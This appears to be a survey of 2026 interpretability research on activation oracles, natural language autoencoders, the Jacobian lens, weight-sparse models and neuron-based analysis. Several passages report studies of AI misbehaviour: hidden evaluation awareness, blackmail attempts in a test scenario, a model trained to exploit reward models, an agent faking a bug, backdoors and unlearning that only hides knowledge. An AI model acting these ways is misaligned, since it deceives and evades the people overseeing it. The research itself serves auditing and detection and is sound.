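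In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) attribute the difficulty to the training signal. VPD evaluates components by the model's final output, so the signal has to pass back through every later layer. Their method compares the components' output with that of the weight matrix itself. They tested both methods on one MLP matrix of Gemma 2 2B by giving a language model five texts and asking which one came from a different component. It answered correctly 62 percent of the time with their components and 20 percent with VPD's, no better than guessing. VPD needs careful tuning, so a poor result on one matrix doesn't prove that it can't work at this size.

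Cao and colleagues also ran their method on an attention matrix of Qwen3-8B. Unlike in VPD, a sparse code of the residual stream, much like an SAE's, determines which components are active. They also dropped VPD's requirement that the inactive components be removable in any combination.

Weight-sparse models must be trained from scratch, and they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues attribute much of this to hardware. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on anything else, including scattered weights. They argue that even a purpose-built chip could not close the gap, because the wiring for arbitrary connections takes up space. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

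Gao and colleagues struggled to keep circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed this as a challenge a year later. They also say that capable models may do some things in ways that no simple description fits.

In a shorter post, also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers described their approach as "a very ambitious bet". One plan is to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and learn from them which circuits to look for in larger models. The other is to bridge a sparse model to a frontier model on a narrow range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal. This would take much less compute than explaining the whole frontier model, but so far they have tested bridges only on a four-layer model trained on Python.

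## 2026: reading activations as words

Researchers who decompose a model's activations or weights still have to interpret the resulting units. Those units may also not include the concept they need, as when Claude 3 Sonnet's largest SAE had no features for many London boroughs. In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that turn an activation into words without a learned dictionary of features. A natural language autoencoder describes the activation in sentences, and the Jacobian lens lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to output.

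### Activation oracles

Before that, researchers had trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues called such a model an activation oracle in December 2025. It receives an activation and a question, such as whether the other model believes it is being tested.

Training an oracle requires activations for which researchers already know the answers. They can get these by instructing a model to do something, such as talk about quantum mechanics, and then asking the oracle what the model is doing. This limits the training data to properties that researchers can set up in advance, but an auditor may be looking for something nobody has thought of. The question can also suggest the answer, so an oracle asked whether the model thinks a user is Russian may answer yes for that reason alone.

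In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found them unreliable. Simple rewordings of a question shifted their scores by about 10 percent. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an invented explanation about a memorable brand name.

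### From an activation to text and back

Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to compress an activation and rebuild it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of text. It needs no questions or labelled answers.

The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of one token's embedding in its prompt, and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description, without access to h or the original text, and outputs an estimate R(z). Training minimises the average of

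loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

with every activation scaled to length 1.

The reconstructor learns from this error by ordinary gradient training, but no gradient passes through the verbaliser's choice of words, so the researchers trained the verbaliser with reinforcement learning. For the open models they studied, the verbaliser wrote several descriptions of each activation, and training made the descriptions that led to the smallest error more likely.

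A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. The researchers therefore began with a summarisation task. They cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next token. The verbaliser learned to produce each summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this warm start, the reconstructions usually explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8.

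The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In early runs without the warm start, reconstruction sometimes improved while the descriptions turned into garbled text. The two models could also have learned to encode information in normal-looking sentences in a way unrelated to their meaning. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the sentences' meaning.

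### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied entirely in Russian. The descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, which would teach the model to guess a user's "real" language. They then found such examples in the training data.

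They also tested whether editing a description could change what the model did. They used the couplet about the carrot, where circuit tracing had earlier found a planned rhyme. They edited the description at the line break, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers scaled the difference and added it to the model's own activation at that token. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

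Steering of this kind might simply promote the word "mouse", a problem that another test avoids. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model answered 42 without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. Steering with a random direction had less effect. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment apparently could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

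#### Unspoken evaluation awareness

To look for evaluation awareness that the model did not express, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Even one false alarm per 100 descriptions would flag about 40 percent of responses, so the method needs a comparison with ordinary use. It flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5 percent of responses, and on seven of these 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

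As expected, the rate also rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on each of the 11 evaluations they tried. These results support using NLAs to compare evaluations, but a rate of 20 percent does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20 percent of the time. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA rate was lower than the share of responses in which the model openly said it suspected a test.

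#### The hidden objective again

NLAs also helped with a version of the 2025 audit, in which a model had learned to exploit errors in reward models. An auditing agent was able to find the root cause without the training data, using only conversations with the model and NLA descriptions. SAE features did not reliably help. The researchers had trained both tools on general text, but they started the NLA from a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents about reward models. A description that mentions those documents could reflect information in the verbaliser's weights as well as in the activation. Information from the weights would still help an auditor, since it comes from the suspect model, but it would not show what the model was representing at that moment.

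### A false sentence can improve the reconstruction

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description incorrectly stated that the text named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle.

An invented example shows why training does not remove such errors. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for Korean history and the second for this chronicle, and its value is (1, 0). The reconstructor produces (0.7, 0) from the phrase "Korean history", so the squared error is 0.09. If the description also names the chronicle, the reconstructor produces (0.9, 0.1), and the error falls to 0.02. The added claim is false, but it improves the first number more than it worsens the second. A low error therefore shows that the description as a whole carries a lot of information about the activation, but it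 is much weaker evidence that any one sentence is true.

The researchers' tests fit this explanation. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. Claims about a text's theme were more reliable than names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

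These checks compared claims about the text with the text itself, which is not possible for claims about what the model suspects or intends. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and then testing these in other ways, as they did with the Russian replies.

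### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic presented a simpler method that cannot produce sentences, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It builds on an older technique called the logit lens, which multiplies a middle-layer activation directly by the unembedding matrix, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The logit lens works well near the end of a model but often gives meaningless tokens earlier, because later layers change how the model represents information.

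The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces the remaining layers with an average of their effects. For one text, researchers can calculate how a small change in the activation at layer l would change the final residual stream at the same token and at every later one. The result is a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian. Averaging it over many tokens and 1,000 short texts gives

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

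and the reading for an activation h is

softmax(U × norm(Jh))

where U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. Each row of UJ is a direction at layer l that belongs to one token in the vocabulary, so the J-lens provides a ready-labelled dictionary with one direction per token.

The averaging separates a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular text. Suppose a direction raises the score of "eight" by 3 in 1 percent of contexts and the score of "spider" by 0.5 in 40 percent. The average effects are 0.03 and 0.2, so the J-lens associates the direction with "spider". When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Claude Opus 4.5, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at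 successively later layers for the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =".

The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they just show the next token. In between, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. Their sum never explained more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained. This is a very poor reconstruction by SAE standards. Gurnee and colleagues claim that this small part of the activations contains word-like units that many other parts of the model read and use. They compare these units to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

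### Swapping one word for another

The J-lens finds directions that make a model say certain words. Unsurprisingly, changing these directions changes the model's reports. The more interesting question is whether the model also uses them for reasoning steps it never writes down.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of two directions and left the rest of the activation unchanged. If "spider" has a strength of 3 and "ant" a strength of 0.2, the swap gives "spider" 0.2 and "ant" 3. After this swap, the model answered that the animal that spins webs has 6 legs. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

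The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the swap would prove little. But swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the model used the middle step first. The researchers also found directions for the middle steps without the J-lens, by averaging activations as in DiffMean. They split each direction into a word-like part, made of up to 25 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The word-like part usually held only 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance but had most of the effect:

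| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| Word-like part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word-like part held fixed | 6% |

The method works better for some concepts than for others. One test examined whether a single direction can serve several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words failed in all 48. The model may do simple arithmetic without these units, or its units for numbers may not match the J-lens directions.

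Some tasks use the same information in another form. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model could also break lines at the right length with no numbers in the J-lens readings, and swapping numbers did not affect where it broke them. When it had to report a line's length, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer.

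### Removing the words

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. Doing this over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy almost to zero on questions that required an intermediate step the model didn't write out. Multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification were almost unaffected. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

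The researchers also removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" while Sonnet 4.5 was in the blackmail scenario. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and the number that attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. In his review of the paper, Neel Nanda objects that removing these directions may mainly stop the model from writing the words. Without "this is a test" in its own earlier output, the model reasons from different text, and that alone could change what it does.

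One training experiment has less of this problem. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested the model without interruptions, asking it to report on work in which an AI agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. Removing 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the original model.

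### Tests on open models

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) includes a replication, which was possible because Anthropic had invited the review and shared a draft of the paper beforehand. Nanda and two colleagues reproduced the multilingual results in Qwen 3.6 27B and found weaker versions of several others. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, perhaps because the model was less capable or because the replication had mistakes.

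The result for questions with a middle step was ambiguous. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. This could happen if "France" and "Paris" share a general French direction and the model never takes a separate step through "France". Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and he finds Anthropic's evidence convincing overall. But for now, the best evidence that these units carry reasoning steps comes from experiments on Claude.

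*J-Space* (2026) reports a simpler reproduction that used Gemma 3 4B and a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This difference is small. *Anthropic’s global workvibes theory* reports an objection by the writer Erik Hoel that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues agree, but in their tests J-lens swaps changed answers substantially more often. Nanda attributes most of the improvement to counting a direction's effects on later tokens as well as on the next one.

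What the J-lens leaves out may also matter. In a forum comment, Pranav Viswanath reported splitting concept directions in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into word-like parts and remainders. Adding a remainder affected the model even when it output a flat denial that anyone had changed its activations.

The J-lens is also limited to single tokens in the model's vocabulary. It showed only "black" for "blackmail", which takes more than one token. Gurnee and colleagues built a version for about 12,700 common words, including longer ones, but each word needs a few hundred extra runs of the model. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, and Nanda's group found that a token meaning "what does it mean" appeared on puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. Steering against this token and three similar ones made the model more likely to miss a pun. The J-lens could easily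 miss the same unit in a model with an English vocabulary, which has no single token for such a phrase.

### How the readings compare with SAE features

| | SAE | NLA | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Learned features, including grammar and formatting | Anything the verbaliser can describe | Mostly concepts that fit in one token |
| Preparation | Training on millions or billions of activations, then labelling | Training two language models | Averaging over 10 to 1,000 short texts |
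| Cost of one reading | One pass through a small network | About 500 generated tokens | One matrix multiplication, then the unembedding |
| Typical error | Missing features and misleading labels | Invented details | Missing concepts and ambiguous words |

Training an NLA takes far more computing than making a J-lens. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage of an NLA took 16 H100 processors a day and a half, or 576 processor-hours. Nanda's group made a J-lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200s, using only four texts, although they did not check it thoroughly. Reading with an NLA is also slow, because a 10,000-token transcript would require about 5 million tokens of description, so investigators have to choose which parts to read.

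An NLA is the easiest to read because its output can describe how concepts relate to each other. A J-lens reading might list "spider", "legs" and "eight", and the reader has to work out how they relate. But the J-lens doesn't use a second language model, which could introduce false details, and its directions come from measured effects on the output. An SAE covers much more of the activation than the J-lens. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the two, at most about 15 percent of SAE features lined up closely with a few J-lens directions, not counting features that just promote the next token. Many of the others tracked things like section headings and page numbers. Nanda expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts, along with many more unimportant ones.

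Gurnee and colleagues also gave each tool to an auditing agent, which had to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. The J-lens did about as well as the NLA on four transcripts and clearly worse on two. However, the comparison favoured the NLA because the answer key came from the earlier NLA study.

One of the two was the conversation where the model replied in Russian. According to the NLA, the model represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, but the J-lens showed no words specific to Russian at those tokens. The agent lost points for reporting this. The J-lens could have missed a representation that was not word-like, or the NLA could have produced a false description. The malformed training data explains the Russian replies either way, but it doesn't show whether the model represented the user as Russian before "vodka" appeared.

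## Late 2026: the argument for returning to neurons

The case for sparse autoencoders and transcoders depended on the belief that a model's own neurons are too mixed to study. In November 2025, researchers at the AI lab Transluce showed that some of the evidence for this belief came from a poor comparison. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "does" rather than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the gap between the scores of the two forms, kept the highest-ranked ones and held all the others at their average values. They then calculated

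faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with nothing) / (original gap − gap with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the original gap is 5, the gap with nothing is 1 and the circuit alone gives 4.6, the faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9.

Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the numbers in an MLP block's output vector. Each of these numbers mixes contributions from all the block's neurons, so they are not neurons themselves. When Arora's team used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller but were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

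The rest of the difference came from how researchers estimate a unit's effect. The usual method averages slopes over a series of steps, which is slow and noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used a newer method, RelP, which needs only one slope per unit because it holds the attention weights, the rescaling factors and part of each neuron's gate fixed. RelP also corrects a double count. A gated neuron multiplies two inputs. If these are 3 and 2, multiplying each input by its slope credits each with the whole activation of 6. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 6. With this method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, roughly as few units as with SAE features. A circuit of neurons also needs no error nodes, because it uses the model's own activations instead of an approximation of them.

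The team then traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched those Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

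This leaves 234 neurons unexplained, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for people to interpret easily. Even a small circuit could consist of neurons that nobody can describe.

### Neurons inside transcoders

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked how many transcoder features are simply copies of neurons. They counted each neuron as two units, one for its positive and one for its negative activations. When a gated neuron is strongly active, its activation is close to the product of its two inputs, and

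(w_gate · x)(w_in · x) = ¼[((w_in + w_gate) · x)² − ((w_in − w_gate) · x)²]

The positive side therefore responds most to the sum of the two input vectors and the negative side to their difference, so each side has one direction to compare with a transcoder feature. They called a feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same neuron.

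In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a minority of each dictionary but were active much more often than the other features. In late layers of Gemma 3, they made up 58 percent of all feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83 percent in the 27-billion-parameter model. They were much rarer in early layers.

Neuron features also accounted for most of the similarity between the transcoders and the MLP block. The researchers compared how the outputs of the block and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about 0.3 for its neuron features alone and 0.05 for the rest. Even 0.3 is a poor match, which supports Olah's worry that a transcoder can reach the right output by a different method.

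Transcoders still found things that single neurons do not show. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the unit that best detected each phrase, then checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 percent of phrases when the unit was a transcoder feature, but for almost none when it was a neuron. In another test, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". No neuron in layer 22 was specific to red, though three neurons with mixed meanings were active. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents the phrases or the colour as single units, but they take the "red" example as preliminary evidence that some neurons really are polysemantic.

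### A new reading of the old evidence

Nick Cammarata went further the same month in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for Goodfire. He argues that most neurons were readable all along, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for those that seemed unreadable. Cammarata had helped find the first polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 and started the OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to describe neurons, so he was revising conclusions he had helped establish.

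Part of Cammarata's case comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He added architectural changes that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. By his judgement, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the retrained network, which had the same number, should have shown it too.

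He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, and found that neurons in a smaller network covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for cars, while a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. This is the most informative of his image results because the two explanations predict different things, and under the superposition hypothesis a smaller network should put more unrelated things into each neuron.

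In the circuit used to introduce superposition, a car neuron fed into several dog neurons. Cammarata found nothing later in the network that recovers "car" from the dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

For language models, he explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect new inputs related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the neuron after training might think its inputs were unrelated, although each step followed from the one before.

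Cammarata calls each side of a neuron, positive or negative, a pole. He estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. The model has about 3.3 million poles, so the last group would contain 66,000 to 131,000. In 2023, the OpenAI project found about 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

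These figures come from different models, tools and standards, so they do not measure how much cleaner neurons have become. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against treating the 90 percent figure as precise.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

The companion paper of November 10, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tests the idea more formally on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few small MLP blocks, called experts. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2 percent to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9 percent. The test is fairly demanding because it changes every layer at once, whereas researchers often insert an SAE at only one.

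To find out how many functions a neuron has, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove each of its strong activations and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped the activations with similar connections into "modes". Activations on passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in each passage. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the model. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare second mode for "tornado". The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

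Research agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and other models tested the descriptions in three ways. In the first test, a judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and it was right 95 percent of the time. Random text makes this test easier because it rarely contains near misses, such as passages about Utah for the Colorado neuron.

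An accuracy of 95 percent would also be too low for monitoring ordinary text. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time, both on those passages and on the rest. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so about 98 percent of its flags would be wrong.

The second test measured whether the description captures the neuron's effect. The researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that perfect guesses would have repaired. For example, if switching the neuron off raised the loss by 0.10 and perfect guesses would remove 0.08 of that, the actual guesses would remove about 0.058. This test is stricter than correlation because it weighs each wrong guess by how much it harms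 the predictions of the model being studied.

In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions must therefore identify something that activates these neurons, though they could omit other inputs that also do.

Four days later, testingthewaters questioned in a LessWrong post how far such results extend. He or she pointed out that they depend on the text the researchers sampled, while the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has seen. The writer asked for tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and also suggested a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt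 does.

### What a neuron adds

Two studies from Anthropic's fellowship programme, both published on November 23, studied neurons mainly through their outputs. A neuron can only add or subtract one fixed vector, however varied the texts that activate it. One neuron promotes "John" in text about a password cracker and in text about a Gospel. It looks polysemantic to someone who reads its inputs, but it adds the same vector each time. The automated description of its inputs does not mention John.

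Shone and Dunlap read these output vectors with the Jacobian lens. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than saying that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning. It also depends on the lens, which could miss information about grammar or formatting in a neuron that also promoted a word.

The same study addresses two other reasons for avoiding neurons. The first was that a concept's representation seemed to change from layer to layer, so neurons in different layers could not be compared. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The second was that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they found that these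 neurons generally stood for related concepts.

A model could store many facts this way without giving each its own neuron. For example, 1,000 neurons can form about 166 million different sets of three, and each fact could use a different set. This resembles the compositional code for shapes and colours in Thorpe's example.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, without training anything or using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data, just as SAE features had done worse than trained probes. In steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods.

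The researchers also compared each neuron in a finetuned model with its counterpart in the original. This is easy because finetuning changes the weights but leaves every neuron in its place, while a newly trained SAE would have new features. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors and emergent misalignment. It also helped explain why most of the tested "unlearning" methods seemed only to hide the dangerous cybersecurity knowledge they were supposed to remove.

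### How many neurons a token needs

The sparsity result in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* came from a single model. On November 28, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reported a test of 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, the group measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

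| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. In the largest model, the share amounts to about 4,600 neurons per layer. Explaining one token completely would therefore require reading far more units than with an SAE, which typically has tens or hundreds of active features per layer but leaves part of the activation unexplained.

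The group also found that the headline figure of 7.8 percent left out the shared expert, which runs on every token in each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues did not remove any activations from this expert's 512 neurons, so their procedure kept 832 of 4,608 neurons, or about 18 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all these neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them, or about 550 per layer, to stay within the same rise in loss. This is still far fewer than in the largest Gemma 3 model.

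The router may also make expert neurons look cleaner than they are. Suppose a neuron responds to semicolons in code and to a certain kind of surname. If the router sends its expert only code, a researcher will see it respond only to semicolons. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent cleanness therefore came from the sorting. The group has not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

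Sorting by the router isn't necessarily a flaw for someone studying the whole model. A neuron that never receives surnames can't respond to them, so in practice it has a single function. But the result would apply to the router and the neuron together, and would be weak evidence about neurons in dense models.

The group's results don't directly contradict Cammarata's estimate, since a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and each could still have a single function. But they weaken the idea that one can understand a model by reading a few strong activations, especially in dense models. The group plans to test the 90 percent figure next.

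### When one job becomes several

Whether a neuron appears to respond to one subject depends on how many of its weaker activations a researcher includes. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. A researcher who reads only the top examples will find one narrow subject, while one who reads further will find either one broad subject or several, depending on whether steam engines and voyages count as the same thing. Cammarata estimates that about 97 percent of the poles he examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are considered, though his samples were small.

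Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a similar effect in Gemma 3 4B. They tested how well a language model could tell one unit's activating texts from another's. With the strongest examples, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. With examples from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores. A neuron's weaker activations formed several coherent groups, so they were not random, but one description would not cover them all.

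Clean strong activations are also poor evidence against superposition, because the toy networks of 2022 used superposition and had neurons with the same pattern. Superposition and Cammarata's account both predict that a neuron's strongest examples will look alike. Under his account, the weak examples should also be related to the neuron's main function, whereas under superposition they should be unrelated to it. His examples fit his account, but settling the question would require people to judge a random sample of weak activations without knowing which neuron each came from.

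Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, but many weaker activations can add up. If 10,000 neurons each add or subtract 0.05 along some direction at random, the total is typically about 5, as much as one neuron with a strong activation. If all the contributions have the same sign, it is 500. The right test is therefore to remove the weak activations together, as Tigges and colleagues did. This degraded their model's performance only slightly, but the largest Gemma 3 model needed more than a fifth of its neurons to keep the degradation that small. In dense models, then, activations well below the top still carry information that the model uses, and researchers know much less about what they mean.

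### Superposition in the residual stream only

On November 27, the AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors proposed a position between the two camps. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), she gives four reasons for believing that a well-trained model working near its full capacity compresses features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons.

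One reason to expect more superposition in the residual stream than in the neurons is that the stream needs much more compression. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, and all of them write to the same 4,096 dimensions, which is 108 neurons per dimension. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their output vectors would have to overlap. Another reason is that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. If neurons read a noisy stream and also mixed features themselves, each layer would add to the noise. Linsefors thinks that correcting these errors would probably not be worthwhile, presumably because the correction would itself take up neurons.

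Her remaining reason is that VPD, the method that splits a model's weights into components, found fewer live MLP components than the model has neurons. If the neurons were in superposition, VPD should have found more components than neurons. But this was a small four-layer model, and VPD's training penalises every component in use, so it may have missed rare ones.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) provides direct evidence for the part about the residual stream. Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer model with a 256-dimensional residual stream and examined its connections. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The researchers attribute this to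 tokens having to share too few dimensions. The connection doesn't pass through any neuron, so the example holds whether or not neurons are clean.

Linsefors's claim about neurons is harder to defend. Most of the 512 neurons in Anthropic's 2023 one-layer model were unreadable, but an SAE found thousands of interpretable features in their activations, including one for Arabic script that matched no neuron. Mixed neurons alone would not count against Linsefors, because, as *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out, they also appear when concepts are merely rotated relative to the neurons. But rotation cannot explain thousands of features in 512 neurons, unless most of those features are products of the SAE's training. Feature splitting shows that some of them are. The Arabic feature, at least, reappeared in a second model with different starting weights.

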